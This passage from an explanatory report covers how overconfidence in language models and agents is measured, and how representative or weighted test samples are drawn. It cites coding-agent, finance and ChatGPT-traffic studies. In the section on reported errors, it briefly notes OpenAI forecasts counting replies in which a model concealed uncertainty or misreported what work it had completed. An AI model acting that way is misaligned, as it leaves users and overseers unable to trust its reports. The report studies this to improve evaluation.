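Estimates fell during the work, and Claude's ended up below its true success rate. But they fell by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed, so the drop was little help in predicting which tasks would fail. Reviewers who saw the finished change gave much higher estimates again. In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before starting because it could not be sure of a setting's exact name. The reviewer saw a plausible-looking change and put the chance at 82%, but the change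 failed.

Discrimination was poor throughout. For estimates made before the work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. For estimates made after the work, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Seeing the solution did not improve discrimination for any of the three models and may have worsened it, though with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the differences could be due to chance.

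The random draw makes these results representative of SWE-bench Pro, but not of what developers ask agents to do. Everyday requests include many small fixes, while the benchmark consists of large changes on which the best models mostly fail. This choice of tasks might explain some of the overconfidence. Suppose each model gave its mean estimate on every task and was perfectly calibrated on some wider range of work. By the filtering formula given earlier, GPT's and Claude's results would follow if tasks the model fails were four to five times as likely to end up in the benchmark as tasks it solves, which is conceivable for a benchmark of hard tasks. For Gemini, the ratio would have to be about 350 to 1, so selection cannot plausibly explain its estimates of 99%.

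The agents could also read the code and see how large a change each task required. A calibrated agent would have used that information to lower its estimates.

### Lowering every estimate or mainly the wrong ones

Telling reviewers to look for bugs after the work was done reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points on all three models. But on a set where most attempts fail, almost anything that lowers the estimates will reduce average overconfidence, including pessimism unrelated to the task.

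A hypothetical agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 25 and states 75% confidence in each attempt. One new prompt lowers every estimate by 50 percentage points. Another lowers them by 20 points on the successes and 60 on the failures, which also averages 50 points.

| | Estimate on successes | Estimate on failures | Overconfidence score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75% | 75% | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
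| Every estimate lowered equally | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Failures lowered more | 55% | 15% | 0 | 0.225 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Both prompts remove the overconfidence, but only the second helps the agent's user tell good work from bad. The first has the better ECE because an agent that always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. It would lose that calibration if the mix of tasks changed. On an easier set with 75 successes out of 100, an agent that always stated 25% would be underconfident by 50 points.

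Kaddour and colleagues checked which of these effects the bug-hunting prompt had. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful changes and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt mostly made it more pessimistic. Statistically adjusting GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the known results reduced its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the bug-hunting prompt reduced it to 0.30. The adjustment needs results from similar tasks and would have to be redone for easier ones.

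For the other two models, the prompt lowered estimates more on failures than on successes. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64. The difference between successes and failures was not statistically significant for either model, so the apparent gain in self-knowledge may not be real. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change in a library catalogue that in fact failed. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the new information out of the results.

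### Tasks written to resemble financial work

Researchers can have experts write imitations of real tasks instead of collecting real ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), experts designed 41 questions that resemble the work of a junior financial analyst, and invented an archive of reports, memos and minutes to go with them. Six models answered each question three times and stated their confidence. In one condition the models received only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to search the whole archive.

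When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported more than 90% confidence in every answer. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, and its accuracy was 82.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported more than 90% confidence in 97 of its 123 answers. Its mean confidence in those 97 was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct. When the models had to search the archive, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 17 percentage points on answers above 90% confidence, and Fable 5 by about 5. Both models were given the same questions, so the questions alone cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol's larger gap.

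These are small numbers from a single author, and the automatic grader was too strict. It rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Across all six models in the full archive, the share of wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about 50% after a provisional re-marking. As with SimpleDevQA, the experts' questions don't show how often real analysts face each kind of task.

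### Whether trained self-assessment carries over to new tasks

Differences between training questions and users' questions would matter less if developers could train a model to judge its own ability and that skill carried over to new kinds of task. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before answering a problem, the model had to choose whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers had the model try each problem five times to measure whether it could solve the problem, then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the result.

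They scored the choices with macro F1, which averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and those it can't. A score of 1 is perfect. The table shows how two of the models did before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.51 → 0.80 |
| Science | Mathematics | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.51 → 0.78 |
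| Science | Science | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| Mathematics | Science | 0.46 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Mathematics | Programming | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.41 → 0.57 |
| Science | Programming | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.41 → 0.63 |

Training helped on every combination, including programming, which neither kind of training covered. Training on science was almost as good as training on mathematics for judging mathematics problems, but the reverse was not true for the 4B model. The 4B model trained on mathematics was also tested on Omni-MATH, a harder mathematics test. It chose to solve 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest, but it scored 0.67, compared with 0.80 on the kind of problems it had trained on.

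Before training, both models attempted every programming problem. Afterwards they attempted 83% to 92%, while a single attempt succeeded on only 57% to 68%. This suggests that the models still skipped too few problems, but it does not prove overconfidence, because a model with a 60% chance of solving each problem might reasonably attempt them all.

Yang and colleagues also found that a model can attempt about the right share of problems while misjudging many individual ones. After training on explanations written by a stronger model, the 4B model chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were correct.

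A model could do well at this by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To check, the researchers compared the trained models' choices on programming problems with their own success and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. A model's choices correlated with its own results at 0.22 to 0.32 after allowing for OLMoE's success, but with OLMoE's results at only 0.04 to 0.09 after allowing for the model's own success. This is more self-knowledge than Moran and Whiting found in models without such training. However, the check used only one other model, and the problems that are hard for OLMoE may differ from those that are hard for models more like Qwen3.

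All these problems came from benchmarks. The study did not test whether the skill carries over to the mix of vague, long and unfinished requests that a chatbot receives, where it is often unclear what would count as a solution.

### Error rates on ChatGPT conversations

Companies that run chatbots can test models on requests like the ones they receive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another model with web access checked the replies for factual errors. The results appear in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The table lists them beside the same models' results on SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI chose to be hard for GPT-4.

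| Model | ChatGPT prompts: wrong claims | ChatGPT prompts: responses with a major error | SimpleQA: wrong answers | SimpleQA: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% | 55% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% | 44% |

The models made far fewer errors on the representative ChatGPT prompts than on SimpleQA, but the choice of questions is only one reason. They could also search the web for the ChatGPT prompts and not for SimpleQA. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run the same ChatGPT prompts with search turned off.

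The models also rank differently on the two tests. On SimpleQA, o3 gave slightly fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 Main, but on the ChatGPT prompts almost twice as many of its responses contained a major error. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by about an eighth, while responses with a major error on the ChatGPT prompts fell by more than three quarters.

The low rates also depend on the grader. People who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be right, catching errors that people had missed. But a grader that wrongly rejected 2% of true claims would account for almost half of a 4.5% error rate.

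None of these figures measures overconfidence, because OpenAI did not publish the models' confidence in the same replies. If 4.8% of a model's responses contain a major error, the model is well calibrated on average when it gives each response a 95% chance of having none. With the same error rate, it would be overconfident if it gave 99.9% and underconfident if it gave 80%. The error rate also doesn't show whether the model expressed doubt in its wrong replies, which users would need in order to catch them.

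The figure to compare with confidence also depends on whether the confidence applies to a single claim or a whole response. GPT-5 Thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, so if 4.5% of claims are wrong, there is about one wrong claim in every three responses. If errors fell at random, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error, though most errors would be minor. Confidence of 95% that a single claim is correct would then be about right, but the same confidence that a whole response has no errors would be much too high.

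A model can make fewer errors simply by answering less often, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did on AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues compare two smaller models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%. GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%, though it also answered slightly fewer correctly, 22% against 24%. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The SimpleQA figures show how much of the improvement came with more caution, but the same can't be worked out for ChatGPT prompts because the published figures leave out how often the models declined.

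### From representative prompts to reported errors

In December 2025, OpenAI again tested factual errors on representative prompts and reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead used conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the same kind of test, with a warning that error rates in real use should be much lower.

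Like the earlier conversations, these are real, but OpenAI has in effect selected the ones in which the model failed. They also include only errors that users noticed. A person who asks about an unfamiliar subject may accept a plausible mistake, so the test probably contains too few of the most harmful errors. It is useful for checking whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but not for estimating how often mistakes occur.

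OpenAI now makes such estimates before release for other kinds of behaviour. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then count unwanted behaviour in the new replies. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92% of the time for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

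Two of the behaviours relate to overconfidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 10% fewer cases of "concealed uncertainty" than for GPT-5.5, and about 30% fewer in which the model misreported what work it had completed. The 10% figure is weak evidence of improvement because OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not correct for the number of behaviours it compared. When it simulated GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the forecasts were also typically off by a factor of 1.5, although errors that affect both models' simulations should partly cancel out.

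Even an exact count of concealed uncertainty would not measure calibration, because the graders look for concealment in the model's written reasoning. They would presumably not count a confident mistake if the reasoning contained no sign of doubt.

### What records of use leave out

Replies to most requests are hard to mark as right or wrong. A test limited to the kind of WildChat conversation that Zhang and colleagues found usable would cover only about 7% of what developers asked for. Checking individual claims, as OpenAI does, covers more conversations, but a reply can contain only true claims and still be bad advice.

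Records of use also depend on what people have learned to expect from a system. Suppose an assistant receives 800 routine requests a week and gets 95% of them right, and 200 difficult ones and gets half of them right. It states 86% confidence in every answer, which matches its overall accuracy. Users then learn to do most of the difficult work themselves and send only 50 such requests a week. Accuracy rises to 92%, and the assistant looks underconfident. Later, news of an upgrade leads people to send 600 difficult requests a week. If the upgrade has not changed the assistant's answers or its confidence, accuracy falls to 76%, and it looks overconfident by 10 points.

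A random sample of last month's requests would represent last month's use, but it would be a poor guide to work that people have not yet trusted the system with. Replaying old conversations with a new model has the same weakness. Repeated requests can also distort the record. A user who gets a bad answer may rephrase the question several times, so one failure can count as several, while a satisfied user leaves after one answer. Researchers can reweight a sample to match a new mix of requests, but only for kinds of request that the sample contains.

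Privacy limits which conversations can be sampled and who can check the sample. For its simulations, OpenAI uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out conversations with images or other media. People who refuse may well ask about different things, such as their health or confidential work. OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers generally cannot see such conversations, so they cannot repeat the measurements or add the missing confidence figures.

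In the same post, OpenAI examined WildChat as a public substitute. Anyone can check results based on it. But the million WildChat conversations behind SimpleDevQA date from 2024 or earlier, when chatbots could do much less, so they contain little of the long, unsupervised work that people now give to agents.

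## How to draw a representative test and correct an unrepresentative one

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Another 27.0% used convenience sampling, such as reusing an existing exam. An exam written for pupils without calculators will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles ordinary numbers.

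An evaluator must first decide which questions the result should cover. A company can then draw a random sample from its usage records, although they have gaps. Someone who has only an unrepresentative test can sometimes correct its result by weighting the questions.

### Choosing the target population

A random sample represents only the population it came from. Hoffrage and Hertwig point out that a fair sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest and of the 10 largest. Life insurers have the same difficulty, because a person's estimated chance of dying within ten years depends on whether the insurer groups people by age, job, health or something else. Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they have no general rule for choosing the right group.

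A company that wants to know whether users can rely on an assistant's confidence needs to test it on the kinds of questions those users will ask, regardless of where the model's confidence came from. Psychologists testing the clues people use to answer questions about cities had a different requirement, because they needed to sample from the cities people had learned those clues from.

The test could still represent any of several populations. Suppose an assistant is underconfident by 2 points on casual questions and overconfident by 10 points on medical ones, whoever asks them. Medical questions make up 10% of all queries, and a wrong answer to one does 20 times as much harm as a wrong answer to a casual question.

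| Target population | Weight of casual questions | Weight of medical questions | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 90% | 10% | −0.8 |
| All queries, weighted by harm | 31% | 69% | +6.3 |
| One nurse's queries, half of them medical | 50% | 50% | +4.0 |

All three scores are correct. The average over all queries describes the product as a whole, but a hospital that relied on it would miss the overconfidence its nurses encounter. The harm-weighted score depends on the factor of 20, which is a judgement, so anyone who publishes such a score should state the factor.

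A tester also has to decide whether to count each distinct question once or every time somebody asks it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Pinterest counts views, not posts, because some posts reach far more people than others. Counting a chatbot question every time somebody asks it likewise measures what users experience.

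Sometimes the population is small enough to test completely. Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest choosing such populations where possible, for example all African states. A shop whose assistant answers questions about the prices of 400 products could test it on all 400, and would then have no sampling error.

### Drawing and grading the questions

A tester might define the target population as "all factual questions in English that users sent to the assistant in March, each counted as often as users asked it". The tester then needs a list of these questions, or a stream of them as they arrive. With a list, a computer can pick 1,000 at random. With a stream, it can give each question a random number on arrival and keep only the 1,000 questions with the smallest numbers so far. Pinterest uses a weighted version of this method every day so it doesn't have to store the whole stream.

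Complaints and flagged conversations cannot replace a random sample. At Pinterest, the measured share of rule-breaking views correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used PRISM, a collection of 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, to test the effect of a biased sample. Users chose which of several responses to continue with, and rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1.

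The researchers sampled chosen responses at about half the rate of rejected ones, much as a complaints process might. The estimated average was too low and stayed too low as the sample grew. If a third of all responses were chosen ones, the error would be about 3 points at any sample size. A larger sample narrowed the margin of error around the wrong figure, so the margin contained the true average less often.

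The test should also reproduce the conditions of use. If the assistant normally searches the web, it should be able to search during the test, and the tester should record confidence in the form that users will see. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government AI evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends matching the prompt format, interaction style and task complexity to real use as far as is practical. It also tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out.

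Every question drawn needs to be graded or counted as excluded. If graders cannot settle 150 of 1,000 answers, and 90% of the other 850 are right, accuracy on the full draw could be anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5%, depending on how many of the 150 are right. A report that gave only the 90% would hide this range. Replacing the unsettled questions with ones that are easier to grade would also hide it, and would change the population that the test represents.

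Human grading is expensive, but grades from people on a random subsample can correct an automatic grader's results. For example, say an automatic grader passes 92% of 10,000 replies. People then grade 400 of these replies, chosen at random, and pass 90%, while the automatic grader had passed 94% of the same 400. Its pass rate on the sample was 4 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 88%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The correction removes the grader's average bias, but a poor grader can make the estimate noisier than one based on the human grades alone. Kawano and colleagues tested this on a benchmark, using predictions in place of a grader. When they had results for 10% of the questions, good predictions reduced the typical error in a category's score from 8.2 points to 7.4, but two weaker sets of predictions raised it to about 10.5.

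### Weighting a test to match real use

A tester can also deliberately draw some kinds of question more often than users ask them. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the population into groups, such as easy and hard questions, and draws at random within each group. A question that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 questions, so it gets a weight of 50. With wᵢ as the weight of question i, and confidence cᵢ and result yᵢ defined as for the unweighted score,

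$$\text{weighted overconfidence score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i(c_i-y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If nobody recorded the chances of selection, the weight can be the group's share of real use divided by its share of the test.

For example, a model states 80% confidence on hard questions and gets 50% right, and states 90% confidence on easy ones and gets 95% right. A test with 80% hard questions shows 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23 points of overconfidence. If only 10% of users' questions are hard, the tester can correct for the difference by weighting each hard question by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and each easy one by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The weighted score is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5 points, or slight underconfidence.

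The same weights work for other measures. Weighting reduces the expected calibration error from 25 points to 7.5. The error stays well above zero because the model's confidence is still too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Weighting costs precision. In a test of 1,000 questions, the 200 easy ones now determine 90% of the result. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

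$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{800\times0.125^2+200\times4.5^2}\approx246.$$

By this measure, the test is about as precise as 246 equally weighted questions. The table compares this division of 1,000 questions with two others, assuming the model always states 80% confidence on hard questions and 90% on easy ones.

| Hard and easy questions | Unweighted score | Weighted score | Effective sample size | 95% margin (points) |
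|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | +23.0 | −1.5 | 246 | ±2.7 |
| 200 and 800 | +2.0 | −1.5 | 941 | ±1.5 |
| 100 and 900 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1,000 | ±1.6 |

The effective sample size is a rule of thumb, because it ignores how much the answers vary. Answers to easy questions vary less, since the model gets nearly all of them right, so the first test is as precise as a simple random sample of about 400. For the same reason, a test with 200 hard questions is slightly more precise than one with 100, even though its effective sample size is smaller. A margin of error of plus or minus 1 point would require a simple random sample of about 3,000.

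*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends reporting the heaviest item's share of the total weight as well as the effective sample size. If one question carried a fifth of the weight, getting it wrong instead of right would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Weighting greatly changed the results of *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of whether language models can detect money laundering. Only 0.12% of transactions in the full data are illicit, so the test keeps all of those and only some of the legitimate ones. On this test, 32.8% of the transactions that the model GPT-OSS-20B flagged were illicit. After weighting back to the full data, the figure was 0.118%, about what it would have been if the model had flagged transactions at random. Weighting did not change the share of illicit transactions that the model caught, which was 79%, because that measure uses only illicit transactions.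 It did change the ranking of models, including which one came first.

### Where weighting fails

Weighting a test's questions cannot make up for the ones it leaves out. In *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, Hertwig and Ortmann imagine a person who knows only that Canberra is Australia's capital, and so assumes it is larger than any other Australian city. Among the country's 20 largest cities, this rule is right for 14 of the 19 pairs that include Canberra, or about 74%. If a quiz compares Canberra only with the five larger cities (Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide), the rule's accuracy is zero, however a researcher weights the questions.

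Weighting cannot undo a filter that removes every question a model answers correctly. The method weights each surviving question by one over its chance of surviving, but questions the model answers correctly have no chance of surviving, so there are none left to weight.

The tester can still work out how much the missing questions could change the overall score. Suppose a filter removed a kind of question that makes up 40% of use, and the weighted score on the other 60% is +10 points. If the model's stated confidence on the missing questions is 85%, its score on them could be anything from −15, if it gets them all right, to +85, if it gets them all wrong. The overall score is then between 0 and +40, and only a sample of the missing questions could narrow that range.

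Weighting also assumes that the test's hard questions resemble the hard questions users ask. The test's may be trickier, since the pooled human data showed twice as much overconfidence on selected sets as on equally hard random ones. In the earlier example, suppose the model also gets half of users' hard questions right but states only 65% confidence on them. Its true score is then −3.0 points, not the −1.5 from the weighted test. The error is small because hard questions are rare. If half of users' questions were hard, the weighted score would be +12.5 points and the true score +5. Grading 200 randomly drawn hard questions from real use would be enough to detect this difference between the test's hard questions and users'.

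The groups can be poorly chosen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026). Weighting by such labels would correct little. Using the tested model's own mistakes to define "hard" would be circular, because every hard question would then be one it got wrong.

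Estimates of real use can also be wrong. If a share h of the questions in real use are hard, the score in the example is 35h − 5 points. At 10% hard questions the model is slightly underconfident, at 14% it is about right on average, and at 20% it is overconfident by 2 points. If nobody knows the share to within a few points, the tester should report the range.

Some researchers estimate weights from the wording of the questions, without sorting the questions into groups. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) trains statistical models on the prompts of an existing programming benchmark and of a new one, then uses these models to weight the old results so that they predict performance on the new prompts. This can correct for differences that show in the text, but not for hidden ones, such as the difference between misleading and ordinary pairs of cities.

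Weights can also help compare how models assign confidence when their accuracy differs. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches another model's, because higher accuracy can lower a model's calibration error without making the model any better at judging its answers. This may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam. Someone deciding how far to trust one of the models still needs its score at its actual accuracy.

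### Uncertainty about questions and about runs

A model's score can change from one run to the next, and also with a different draw of questions. NIST separates two targets that call for different margins of error. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For n questions drawn independently, with k runs of each, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is

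$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nk},$$

where the first variance measures how much the chance of success differs between questions, and the second how much results vary when the model repeats a question. For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears because the questions are fixed.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, with a between-question variance of 0.10 and a within-question variance of 0.06.

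| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to grade | 95% margin, generalized accuracy | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±5.5 points | ±3.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±4.5 points | ±1.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.8 points | ±1.1 points |

Asking each of 200 questions ten times provides a lot of information about those 200 but adds little about the population they came from. For the same number of answers, new questions are much more useful, unless each one is expensive to write or collect.

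The margin of error for a score on a filtered benchmark applies to other questions that would have passed the same filter. The usual formula for this margin can be unreliable in small tests, so *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Questions from a common source also carry less information than unrelated ones, as with the Konstanz pairs that reused the same 25 cities. If a test has m questions from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of about

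$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school mathematics problems made by changing details in templates, and found a correlation of about 0.74 between problems from the same template. At that correlation, ten problems from each of ten templates give about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. Across repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates and 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. Ordinary 95% margins of error, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

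On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for shared sources more than tripled the standard error on some evaluations. For records of chatbot use, the source might be a user or a conversation. Drawing one question from each of many users avoids most of this correlation, while drawing whole conversations requires wider margins of error.

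### A random set and a stress set

Random sampling can miss the rare cases that matter most. If an assistant gives dangerously wrong medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model failing 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a failure. By the same calculation, if the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

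Stratified sampling partly solves this problem. Pinterest uses a risk score to sample suspicious posts more often, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. It also gives every post in its records at least a small chance of selection. An AI company could oversample medical questions in the same way. Grading errors become more serious as failures become rarer. When 0.1% of items are bad and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones, about half of the flagged items are false alarms, so people need to give them a second check.

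A sample of ordinary use cannot show what happens under attack, however it is weighted, because attackers search for whatever works and then repeat it. It also cannot cover an emergency that has not happened yet. For these cases, testers need a stress set, which is a set of questions chosen to find failures.

A report can show the two sets side by side. Both sets below are invented, and the random set continues the earlier example.

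| | Random set | Stress set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 factual questions, drawn at random from one month's use | 300 questions that experts wrote to mislead the model |
| Mean stated confidence | 89% | 85% |
| Correct | 90.5% | 40% |
| Overconfidence score (points) | −1.5, with a margin of ±1.7 | +45 |
| Claim the result supports | On that month's factual questions, the model's average confidence was close to its accuracy | Questions of these kinds can lead the model into confident mistakes |

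Pooling all 1,300 questions would give a score of about +9, but that score would not describe any defined population. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the US government's ARIA programme already separates ordinary model tests, deliberate attempts to cause failures and trials with human users into different layers of evaluation.

The random set can show how much the stress set's failures matter in everyday use. The tester defines each kind of misleading question without looking at the model's answers, then counts how many of the 1,000 random questions fit. If five do, and the model is as overconfident on them as on the stress set, they add about 0.2 points to its average overconfidence. Those failures could still deserve urgent attention if the questions concern drug doses.

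A stress set is most useful for comparing models when good and bad models score differently on it. Kaur shows that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish between them. Similarly, if well-calibrated and badly calibrated models all score +45 on the stress set, that score cannot help a developer choose between them, though the individual mistakes may still show what to fix.
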